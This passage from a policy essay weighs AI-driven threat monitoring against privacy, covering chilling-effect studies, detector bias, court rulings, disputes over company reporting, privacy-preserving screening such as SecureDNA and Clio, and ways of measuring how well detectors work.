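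Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the June 2013 publicity about the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance as a natural experiment. He counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months. Views fell by between a fifth and a third after the revelations, depending on the comparison, and the longer trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop.

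Penney's design cannot rule out every other cause, because interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. It also counts views rather than people, so it can't show whether many readers became slightly more cautious or a few stopped altogether. But in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) found a similar pattern when they compared Google searches before and after June 2013 in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that raters considered sensitive both personally and to a government.

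Surveys support the same conclusion but deserve less weight, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Penney later asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would respond to several kinds of monitoring. About three in five said government surveillance would make them less likely to discuss certain topics online.

Monitoring of chatbots might chill speech more than these studies suggest, because a conversation can reveal much more about a person than the fact that they read about the Taliban. People are also learning that strangers may read what they type. Business Today mentions reports that contractors who check the quality of Microsoft Copilot's image editor can see users' prompts and uploaded photographs. But the effect could also be weaker, since the 2013 revelations were a shock and people may get used to surveillance they have long known about.

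Chilling speech can also lead to deaths. After a 1976 ruling by California's supreme court, many US states required therapists to warn the potential victims of dangerous patients. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted such duties at different times and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. He attributes the increase to some dangerous patients avoiding treatment or hiding their thoughts, and to some therapists avoiding such patients. This is a single study, and states that adopt a duty may differ from others in ways it does not capture. A chatbot is also a poor substitute for a therapist. But if chatbot conversations sometimes calm people down or lead them to a doctor, losing those conversations would offset part of the benefit of referrals.

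### Mistakes that fall unevenly

False positives affect some groups more than others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly between developers, and some of the most accurate algorithms were also among the fairest, so better engineering can remove much of the gap.

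*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) is closer evidence for a detector that reads text. Classifiers trained on widely used sets of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers learned this from human labellers, who made the same mistake. Labellers marked fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers drew attention to the dialect. Current language models may do better, but AI companies have not published error rates by group for their violence classifiers.

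Some unfairness would remain even with perfect engineering. A detector's false positive rate follows from its sensitivity s, its precision v and the base rate p:

false positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 10% in two groups, and real threats make up 1% of the first group and 2% of the second. Its false positive rate is then about 8% in the first group and 17% in the second. An alarm is equally likely to be correct in either group, but a harmless member of the second is twice as likely to be flagged. A company could equalise the false positive rates, but then either sensitivity or precision would differ between the groups.

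Nobody knows the true base rates, and the recorded rates depend partly on where the police have looked. If officers watch one group twice as closely and therefore record twice as many threats there, a detector trained on their records will keep directing them to that group.

### Uses that nobody planned

Function creep is the use of a surveillance system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Google's Location History is a well-documented example. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and people used it to remember a restaurant or measure a walk. In 2016 Google received its first geofence warrant, a court order to identify the phones near a crime scene. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) records 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The police were investigating real crimes with a judge's approval, so this was not abuse, but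 a record that most users thought of as their own had become a way to search for suspects among everyone nearby.

Other changes of purpose are more troubling. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* lists several in the United States. Immigration officers looking for people to deport have used medical and financial information that people gave the government under a promise of privacy. In 2025, the State Department began using AI to search the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for alleged sympathy with terrorists. The second case is especially relevant here because software that looks for support for terrorism can easily flag lawful political opinions. The essay argues against such systems and does not estimate how often they change purpose.

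A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be for a supplier to limit what a government does with AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department insisted on "any lawful use" and threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems.

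Amodei was concerned that the law permits too much surveillance. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Until recently, the number of analysts limited how much of this an agency could do.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes months of negotiations that reached an impasse over the two exceptions. In March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work. Two courts then ruled differently under separate laws. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a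 California court set aside one designation in August because the law behind it covers sabotage by an adversary. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law was concerned with what the company did, not why.

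None of this proves that the department used Claude to watch Americans or planned to do so. The account of the negotiations comes mainly from Anthropic. The department also has a serious argument that elected governments and courts, rather than a private company, should decide how a state uses its tools. But the dispute is good evidence that a supplier's promise to restrict a system to certain purposes is a weak safeguard. A government can go to another supplier, and it can now penalize the first one for the restriction. A person who accepts monitoring because of a company's stated policy is therefore relying on a protection that may not last.

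### Surveillance that keeps rulers in power

The most serious form of function creep is a government's use of threat detection against its opponents. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares Chinese local governments' contracts for facial recognition with records of protests and other unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and later unrest was lower where they had bought more.

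The second result is hard to interpret because a government that buys cameras may do other things at the same time, such as hiring police. The researchers partly addressed this by using weather data. People protest more in suitable weather, but this effect was weaker in places that had bought more facial recognition. Spending on repression also helped pay for better surveillance, because the companies that won the contracts went on to develop more products, including commercial ones.

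*AI-tocracy* suggests that facial recognition can make an existing government harder to challenge. It covers one country that already had an authoritarian government, so it doesn't show that facial recognition would turn a democracy into a dictatorship. The cameras it studied also watched streets rather than private conversations. With little modification, a system that finds people planning violence could find people planning a strike, because both groups discuss a time, a place and who will come.

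### What the law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. For decades, courts held that people lose most of this protection for information they give to a company, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records. If this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, applied fully to chatbots, the police could demand users' conversations without a warrant.

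The Supreme Court has limited the third-party doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police conduct a search when they obtain a week of a person's phone location records, because the records reveal so much and people can hardly live without a phone. In *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, it extended this to two hours of Google Location History. The government had argued that users chose to turn the feature on. The majority replied that Google repeatedly prompted them to, and that using a phone's ordinary services doesn't amount to sharing one's life with the state.

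The majority also compared Location History to emails, documents and a "personal journal," which people reasonably consider their own even when a company stores them. Conversations with a chatbot fit that description at least as well. So the police would probably need a warrant to demand them, though the Supreme Court has not directly ruled on this.

According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the Court did not decide whether a geofence warrant, which covers many people whom nobody suspects, can ever be valid. It also left open whether a warrant can require a company to name everyone who searched for certain words. The equivalent for an AI company would be an order to identify everyone who had asked about a particular poison. In dissent, Justice Alito objected that the ruling would not help the man who brought the case, because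 the police had relied on a warrant in good faith.

These rulings restrict the government, so they do not stop a company from scanning its own service and making a referral to the police. A federal law on stored communications lets providers disclose messages voluntarily if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. A referral can therefore give the police a conversation that they would have needed a warrant to demand. *Chatrie* concerned data that the police had compelled a company to hand over, so it did not clearly stop agencies from buying data, the practice that worried Amodei.

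If Congress ordered companies to search every conversation for threats, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government, and the searches would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the material they find without requiring them to search for it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It would cover a score that combined someone's age, nationality and purchases, but probably not a classifier that flags a written plan to attack a school. Many real detectors would fall between the two. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security,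 which is where governments most want prediction.

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, but it required safeguards at every stage, including independent approval before interception starts and review afterwards. The court found the British system inadequate because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms to be used, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

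### Lawsuits and duties to report

These rules limit what governments may collect, but lawsuits are pushing companies to report more. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting accuses OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product, and aiding and abetting the attack. The province wants OpenAI to help pay for a new school and to change ChatGPT, according to Narcity. Tom's Hardware counts 37 other US lawsuits over the same shooting. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, citing a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and sought a temporary injunction in September, according to the Tom's Hardware article on the Lee County case.

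OpenAI has apologised for not alerting the police about the shooter's account and has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that British Columbia is the proper place to hear them. It has also cited her privacy as a reason for not alerting the police. The province replies that OpenAI already had her name, email address and approximate location, and that the company's privacy policy allowed disclosure to protect the public. This reply is incomplete, because holding someone's data is different from giving it to the police. But OpenAI had told users in the policy that it might make such disclosures, so she had no promise of secrecy.

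The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands," according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. Their accusation also describes the difficulty. Suppose a referral costs a company $500 in staff time, and a missed attack costs it $100 million in damages. If the company pays nothing for a wrong referral, it saves money by reporting anyone with more than a one in 200,000 chance of attacking. In the chatbot example, about one in 1,300 flagged users was dangerous, so the company would save money by reporting all 1.2 million of them without human review.

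Real companies have other reasons for restraint, including their reputation and the risk of losing users. But none makes them consider the full harm to a person the police visit. A court could correct the imbalance by holding companies liable only when they ignored strong evidence, or by also letting people sue over careless referrals.

A legal duty could set a clearer standard. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the Canadian government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held liable for criminal conduct arising from their products. This would put pressure on companies to report without defining when they must. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a narrower duty. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The act also forbids governments from requiring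 hosting services to monitor everything. It is unclear how far a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

A company can avoid a duty to report by looking less, unless it also has a duty to look. OpenAI would have had nothing to report about the shooter's first account if it had never run a classifier. Negligence lawsuits partly counteract this, since they can punish a company for missing what it should have noticed. But together, a reporting duty and these lawsuits push companies to watch everyone and report even doubtful cases, unless the law also specifies how strong the evidence must be.

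### Would the tyranny be worse than the attacks?

Critics of comprehensive surveillance say it could lead to a tyranny worse than the attacks it prevents. In *Death by Government*, Rummel (1994) estimated that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Historians dispute the total, but no estimate of killings by terrorists comes close.

A tyranny could also last longer if its rulers detected every conspiracy against them. If a worldwide monitoring system had a 0.1% chance each year of falling into the hands of people who used it to stay in power permanently, the chance over a century would be about 9.5%. Bostrom's defenders can reply that Rummel's figures describe a past in which no private person could kill millions. The comparison would change if private people gained that ability. Even Ćirković, who warns against surveillance, allows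 in a footnote that something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

The critics add that surveillance may radicalise people. Ćirković, who proposed the Ye Wenjie effect, fears a vicious circle in which governments respond to the new radicals with still more surveillance. Research on harsher measures gives this idea some support. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six policies used between 1969 and 1992, and found more evidence that they had increased the risk of new attacks than that they had reduced it. The only clear success was a large military operation in 1972. The policies included detention without trial, which people resent far more than software they never notice, but people would notice a system that sent armed police to 12,000 innocent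 people.

Defenders of monitoring answer that a successful attack would lead to harsher surveillance than careful prevention would. Government responses to earlier attacks give this argument some support.

| Attack | Response | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 | Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days, and the NSA later used it to collect phone records in bulk | Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the provision expired in 2020 |
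| The same attacks, UK response | Parliament allowed indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial | The highest court ruled against it in 2004, and Parliament replaced it with control orders |
| Paris, November 2015 | The government declared a state of emergency, with house arrests and searches that needed no judge's approval | It lasted almost two years, and Parliament then put several of the powers into ordinary law |
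| Tokyo, 1995 | Parliament banned sarin, the nerve agent that Aum Shinrikyo had released on the underground | A commission refused to dissolve the group in 1997, and a 1999 law let the authorities monitor it closely |

In the first three cases, governments acted quickly, took broad powers and gave up only some of them, usually years later. Japan's response was much narrower, even though the attackers had used a chemical weapon and had tried to make biological ones. A crackdown is therefore likely but not inevitable. These four cases are not a random sample, since attacks that change nothing are easily forgotten. None of the attacks killed more than about 3,000 people. After one that killed millions, even a government as restrained as Japan's would probably demand much broader powers.

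Companies can react the same way. Since Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has referred users to the police far more often. New criteria it was already preparing may explain part of the increase, but the shooting and the lawsuits surely made it harder to defend being cautious about referrals.

The defenders' argument also requires that careful prevention works. The US agencies that missed the September 11 hijackers had failed to follow up on leads they already had, and the bulk collection of phone records that came afterwards apparently added little. So the government's reaction gave up a good deal of privacy for little security, which is a reason to prevent attacks but also to doubt that collecting more data is the way to prevent them.

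The argument can be put as a rule. Leaving aside the lives it saves, prevention protects liberty on balance if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × C

where c is the liberty that people lose to the prevention, C is what they would lose in a crackdown after an attack, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an attack without and with the prevention. If prevention cuts the chance of an attack over ten years from 10% to 5%, the crackdown must be at least 20 times as costly as the prevention. Following up a relative's warning meets this condition easily, since it affects few people and most of them briefly. Scanning every conversation might meet it if the company reports rarely and the data never serves another purpose. Bostrom's freedom tag could not, because no crackdown could be 20 times as intrusive as a camera around everyone's neck. Its defenders would have to justify it by the lives it saved.

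## Can the risk be lowered with less watching of people?

Monitoring is easier to justify when it takes less liberty from people who have done nothing wrong. Better engineering might let detectors identify threats while revealing almost nothing else. Defenders could also rely less on monitoring by controlling who gets dangerous tools or by making attacks do less damage.

### Revealing one fact and nothing else

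A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain structured transparency. This means deciding in advance who may learn what, when they may learn it, and how they may use it, then building a system that enforces those rules.

Ordinary inspection tends to reveal too much. Showing a driving licence at the door of a bar reveals everything on the card, but nobody would trust a date of birth cut out of it. Whoever sees the information can also copy it and use it for something else. An overseer appointed to prevent this would also see everything and might misuse it.

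Trask and colleagues list five conditions that a system may have to meet, and illustrate them with a letter.

| Condition | What it requires | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who handle the information cannot read it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work out more than the sender meant to reveal | The writer leaves out sensitive details |
| Input verification | The recipient can check who supplied the information | The signature |
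| Output verification | The recipient can check that nobody tampered with it on the way | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake in the information has a guarantee that it will serve only the agreed purpose | A safe that only the recipient can open |

With paper documents, these conditions conflict because an inspector has to open the envelope to check the contents. Cryptography can reduce the conflict by letting several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can read. For example, an auditor could test a monitoring system for abuse without seeing anyone's conversations. Some of these methods need a lot of computing power, and in 2020 the general-purpose software for them was still immature.

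### Screening DNA without reading it

Companies that make synthetic DNA need a system of this kind. Their customers may regard a sequence as a trade secret, and a public list of dangerous sequences would help attackers. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to develop, is designed to keep both secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe these steps:

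1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random value and sends it to a group of key servers, which scramble it with a secret key and send it back.
3. The software removes the disguise. This leaves a fingerprint of the piece that nobody could have made without the key servers.
4. The software sends the fingerprints to a database, which holds fingerprints of dangerous sequences made in the same way.
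5. The database returns a verdict (accepted, alert or denied) and a signed, dated record of the check.

The pieces are so short that, without a key, someone could fingerprint every possible piece and work out which one any fingerprint came from. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many pieces anyone can submit. No server holds the whole key. In one arrangement that Baum and colleagues describe, three of five servers must cooperate, and they regularly change their shares of the key, so a thief would need to break into three of them between changes. If nothing in an order matches, the order reveals to the database its length and perhaps whether it shares pieces with other orders, but not its contents.

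The developers tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter fragments that companies had already made. It would have refused about 0.4% of the genes, all closely related to a listed hazard. The test is good evidence about false positives but doesn't measure how many dangerous orders the system would miss. Scientists who need hazardous DNA for legitimate work can get an exemption and prove they have it with a hardware key. The software checks every order, but only the few customers whose orders match a hazard have to justify themselves.

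This kind of screening still works once attackers have a good open-weight model, because someone who gets advice offline still needs the DNA. AI may help attackers disguise a sequence, so the database has to keep improving. A more basic weakness is that the system applies only to laboratories that choose to use it, as *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) points out.

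### Studying conversations in bulk

Conversations are much harder to match against a list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI models to read users' conversations so that its analysts see only summaries. A model records features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups conversations on similar topics, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can browse from broad categories, such as writing help, down to narrow ones, such as help with a dark comedy.

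Clio protects privacy in four steps. First, Anthropic instructs the model to leave private details out of its notes on each conversation. After the conversations are grouped, the software discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic also instructs the model to leave private details out of its description of each remaining group. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained after all four steps. This result is not a mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since challenged the protections.

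Anthropic relaxed these protections when it used Clio to look for misuse. It kept the small groups, skipped the final check, and let a few authorised staff link the results to accounts. Some loss of privacy is unavoidable at this point, because a company must identify an account to ban it.

Using Clio this way, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a classifier that judged each one separately would have missed the pattern. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers, which had been flagging job applications, ordinary programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Correcting such mistakes gives reviewers less reason to read innocent users' conversations.

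But Tamkin and colleagues say Clio cannot determine what a user intends and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Most of the 1,000 dangerous users in the chatbot example would presumably be acting alone, so they would not form a group. Clio could therefore replace some reading of conversations when looking for organised abuse, but not when looking for a lone attacker. It also covers only Anthropic's own service, so it would miss both organised groups and lone attackers if they moved to an open-weight model.

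Clio is also cheap. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or roughly $490 per million. At that price, a government that cared less about privacy could afford to analyse everyone's conversations without Clio's protections.

### Scanning on people's own devices

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot scan its contents. Client-side scanning instead checks messages and files on the user's phone or computer, before encryption or after decryption. The software might compare an image's fingerprint with those of known illegal images, or use a trained model to recognise new illegal images or suspicious text. Supporters say it protects privacy because little or no information leaves the device unless something matches.

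Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers argue in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that this protection is largely an illusion. They regard scanning everyone's device as bulk interception, even if the work is automated and spread over millions of phones. Such scanning could also search files the user never sent to anyone, and users can't check what the software is looking for. Only a policy decision would stop a scanner built to find child abuse images from looking for other material, and a software update could extend it from pictures to text.

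Abelson and colleagues also warn that criminals, hostile states or a violent partner could exploit a phone's security flaws to turn the scanner against the phone's owner, while knowledgeable offenders could evade it. Apple's 2021 proposal was unusually cautious, since it covered only photographs that users backed up to iCloud and looked only for certified illegal images. Abelson and colleagues judged that even this was not secure and trustworthy, and found no design that would help the police substantially without undue risk to everyone else.

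The objection about evasion matters less than the others because many offenders are careless. The objection about scope is stronger because a scanner on every phone could very easily be extended to other purposes.

The EU has argued over message scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. In July 2026, member states adopted interim rules by 25 votes to one, with one abstention, according to tportal's *'Kontrola chata'*. The rules allow companies to scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028 but don't require it. They don't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, and KOSMO's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that their wording also excludes scanning those messages before encryption.

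The permanent law is still in dispute. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wants companies to search only particular users' messages, with a judge's permission. Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports, from a leaked diplomatic cable, that at least nine governments want to let companies look for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them.

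Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But on 2 December, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that negotiators had still not agreed on important points, and that civil society organisations were warning that more surveillance was being put back into the law. The final talks were due on 8 December.

Detecting grooming is the part of this dispute closest to detecting planned violence, because software has to judge a person's intentions from a conversation. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 scientists told the EU that nobody can currently build a detector of grooming or new images with an error rate below a few percent. Even with a 1% error rate, software that checked a billion harmless messages a day would raise 10 million false alarms daily. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection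 organisation, thinks such objections misunderstand how detection works, and says the problem is too large for searches limited to individual suspects.

### Who sets the target, and what follows a match

None of these techniques determines what a system should look for. A dog trained to find banned books would reveal as little about the rest of the bag as a dog trained to find explosives. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and say people should ask "ideal for whom?" about any ideal flow of information.

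Secret lists make that question harder to answer. With SecureDNA's design, nobody needs to know the full list of hazards, which hides it from attackers but also prevents the public from checking it. This secrecy is probably acceptable for DNA, since a wrong entry would mainly delay some research, and the customer would see the refusal and could complain. A secret list for private messages would be much more dangerous. A government could add a protest slogan, and people whose messages matched might never learn why the police were interested in them. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each change would help, as long as no single government controlled them all.

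Encryption doesn't change the base rate either. With the error rates in the chatbot example, a perfectly private detector would still flag 1.2 million harmless people. Everyone else's conversations would stay private, but someone would have to read the flagged ones or act without reading them. The rules for handling flagged material can be lax even where the technology protects privacy well. KOSMO notes that the EU's interim rules expressly require a person to confirm possible grooming and previously unknown images before a company reports them, but don't expressly require this for every match with a known image.

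### Controlling dangerous tools

Limiting who can use a dangerous tool reduces the number of people who need watching. With tiered access, an AI developer gives the public a restricted version of a model and gives approved users more of its capabilities. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get full cyber capabilities.

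Keeping a capability from everyone would also keep it from defenders. Under a strategy called differential access, developers would plan each release so that defenders benefit first. They would offer low-risk capabilities widely and encourage defenders to adopt them. For riskier ones, they would check users' identities and control which functions each user could use. They would restrict the riskiest to a few closely monitored defenders. A developer whose model could find complex software flaws might first give it to vetted researchers and the people who maintain widely used free software, so they could repair flaws before others found them.

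Many of the organisations that most need protection, such as schools and small hospitals, lack the staff to use such a model even if they are allowed to. Early access is therefore more useful to software suppliers and security companies, whose work protects thousands of customers. The operator could also keep the riskiest models to itself, run test attacks on other organisations at their request, and give them the results.

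Tiered access could greatly reduce the number of people who need watching. If one person in a million is malicious, 100 million users would include about 100 malicious people, while 10,000 approved users would include 0.01 on average. But malicious people have more reason to apply than most, so the real number would depend on how well the developer checked applicants. An approved user might also turn malicious, or someone might steal their password, so developers would still have to monitor approved accounts.

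Identity checks also intrude on privacy. They give the developer a list of named people who want to study break-ins or pathogens, which a thief or a government could find useful. Someone researching a sensitive subject may also give up rather than send a passport to an AI company.

Technology can reduce this loss of privacy in the same way as for the driving licence. Trask and colleagues describe credentials that let a person prove one fact without revealing the rest. A researcher could, for example, prove that an accredited laboratory employs her without giving her name. But if she misused the model, someone would need a way to identify her. One solution is for the laboratory to keep her name and disclose it only under a court order.

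Restrictions on an AI model, such as tiered access, only delay misuse until a comparable open-weight model appears, which takes about four to seven months for cyber tasks. Restrictions on physical tools last longer because laboratory equipment and virus samples can't be downloaded. In biology, checks on DNA and equipment could therefore remain useful long after checks on AI models have lost most of their effect.

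### Making attacks do less damage

The expected harm from attacks is the number of attempts times the share that get through times the average damage from each one that does. Halving the average damage therefore helps as much as halving the detector's miss rate, and it doesn't require anyone to identify an attacker.

In cybersecurity, much of this work is ordinary maintenance. Suppose criminals need two days to turn a newly announced flaw into an attack. A business that installs the update after 14 days is exposed for 12 days, while one that installs it the next day is not exposed. Backups help when attackers get in anyway or exploit the flaw before an update exists. A hospital that can restore its systems in a day has much less reason to pay a ransom than one that would need a month. But intruders also attack backups, so at least one copy should be out of their reach. Backups also can't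 make stolen medical records private again, so detecting intruders trying to copy data is still important.

For an epidemic, the equivalent is to slow the spread before anyone knows there is an outbreak. Better ventilation, air filters and germicidal lighting remove or inactivate airborne pathogens without a test to identify them. In the outbreak example, infections doubled every three days. If each infected person infects two others after three days, cutting transmission has these effects:

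| Cut in transmission | Others infected by each person | New infections on day 30 | New infections on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1,000 | More than the world's population |
| 25% | 1.5 | 58 | 740,000 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 6 | 440 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The percentages are assumptions, and the real effect of cleaner air would depend on the disease and on how many buildings had cleaner air. But even the 25% cut makes a vaccine that takes 100 days far more useful. It also makes delays in detection and in the health response less harmful. If a response takes a week to start, infections grow about 2.6-fold in that week instead of fivefold.

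Good masks could reduce transmission further once people know about the outbreak, especially among nurses, power-station staff and others who can't stay at home. Governments would have to stockpile the masks beforehand. Neither masks nor clean air would do much against a disease that spreads through food or insects.

These measures are examples of what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order in which they arrive matters most. If a dangerous capability is five years away and the defence against it is eight, the world will be exposed for three years. Delaying the capability by a year and bringing the defence forward by two would close the gap.

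The principle is harder to apply when one technology serves both attack and defence. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so speeding up its development is useful only if defenders get it early and fix the flaws it finds. Air filters and masks are safer to promote because they are of little use to an attacker. They also protect people from ordinary flu and laboratory accidents, so the money isn't wasted if no attack ever comes. But a building's owner pays for the filters, while much of the benefit goes to people its occupants would otherwise have infected, so owners will probably buy too few unless governments require or subsidise them.

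These protections still work when attackers use open-weight models. A filter is equally effective whichever model an attacker consulted, and a company can restore its files whether a person or an AI encrypted them. Attackers with better models may still look for attacks that the defences do not cover, so the defences will need updating. Defenders can also run open-weight models themselves, which may be the cheapest way for a small organisation to check its own systems.

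Some threats still require finding the person who poses them. Locked doors and fast medical care can reduce the deaths in a shooting, but a gunman needs no advanced AI that a company could withhold and no DNA order that software could match. The same is true of someone who stalks and plans to kill a former partner. A biologist who releases a pathogen may infect fewer people if the air is clean, but he can try again until someone stops him. If he works in an approved laboratory, he has already passed the identity checks, and his colleagues may be the only people who could notice what he is doing.

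## What evidence would settle the question?

Nobody has deliberately caused a global catastrophe in the past 25 years, but this is not strong evidence that defences are working, because the yearly risk could still be high. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three. If something has not happened in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If each year counts as one attempt, the upper limit after 25 years is about 12% a year.

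The rule comes from asking how high the yearly risk p could be before 25 years without a catastrophe became surprising. The chance of that happening is (1 − p)^25, which falls to 5% when p is 11.3%. The simpler 3/n approximates this limit and works best when n, the number of years, is more than 30.

| True yearly risk | Chance of 25 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 78% |
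| 5% | 28% |
| 12% | 4% |

The record is good evidence against an annual risk of 12%, but it barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. It is weaker evidence if capability is growing. If the risk had doubled every five years, the same record would be compatible with a risk of up to 33% in the latest year.

The 12% figure is an upper limit on the risk, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and recommends including whatever else is known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. For example, someone might list ten kinds of catastrophe, none of which has happened in 25 years, and give each a yearly risk of 12%. Together they would imply a 72% chance of at least one in any given year, which 25 years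 without any rules out.

### Counts that rise for several reasons

A count of foiled plots or banned accounts can rise because there are more threats, because detectors find a larger share of them, or because someone has loosened the definition. Such counts can also mislead when reporting rules change. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in a year, after a 2024 law began requiring companies to make them.

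NCMEC's reports with a link to generative AI rose from about 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, a 22-fold increase. But more than 1.1 million of them came from an Amazon service that had scanned AI training data. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that these were matches with known images of real victims, so they didn't show that anyone had used AI to make abuse material. Without the Amazon reports, the increase is about sixfold. NCMEC knew little about where the images came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

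OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose by 69%, from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 to 126,597 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* notes that one user or one image can lead to several reports, so the number of offenders is unclear.

Percentages can mislead too. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. Facebook acknowledged that this rate leaves out what the company misses, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. If software finds 97 hateful posts, users report three and nobody notices another 900, the rate is 97% even though the company has caught only a tenth of the posts.

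### Planting cases with a known answer

To measure sensitivity, testers need to know how many threats a detector examined, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. Undercover officers do this at airports by trying to carry banned items through security. In 2015, ABC News reported that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests, a sensitivity of about 4%. The AI Cyber Challenge used the same method, planting flaws in software.

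The rule of three also shows how many tests are needed. If a detector catches all of 300 planted cases, its miss rate is probably below 1%. For a world where 100 million people could cause a catastrophe, the earlier table gives a detection rate of 99.99%. Confirming that rate would take 30,000 planted cases without a miss. Measuring progress also takes many tests. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a miss rate had fallen from 10% to 5%, testers would need about 435 cases before the change and 435 after.

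Planted cases measure a detector's performance only against threats the testers thought of. Testers can make the cases more realistic by adapting real ones and keeping them secret from the people who build the detector. Testers using a chatbot would also have to intercept any referral before the police acted on it.

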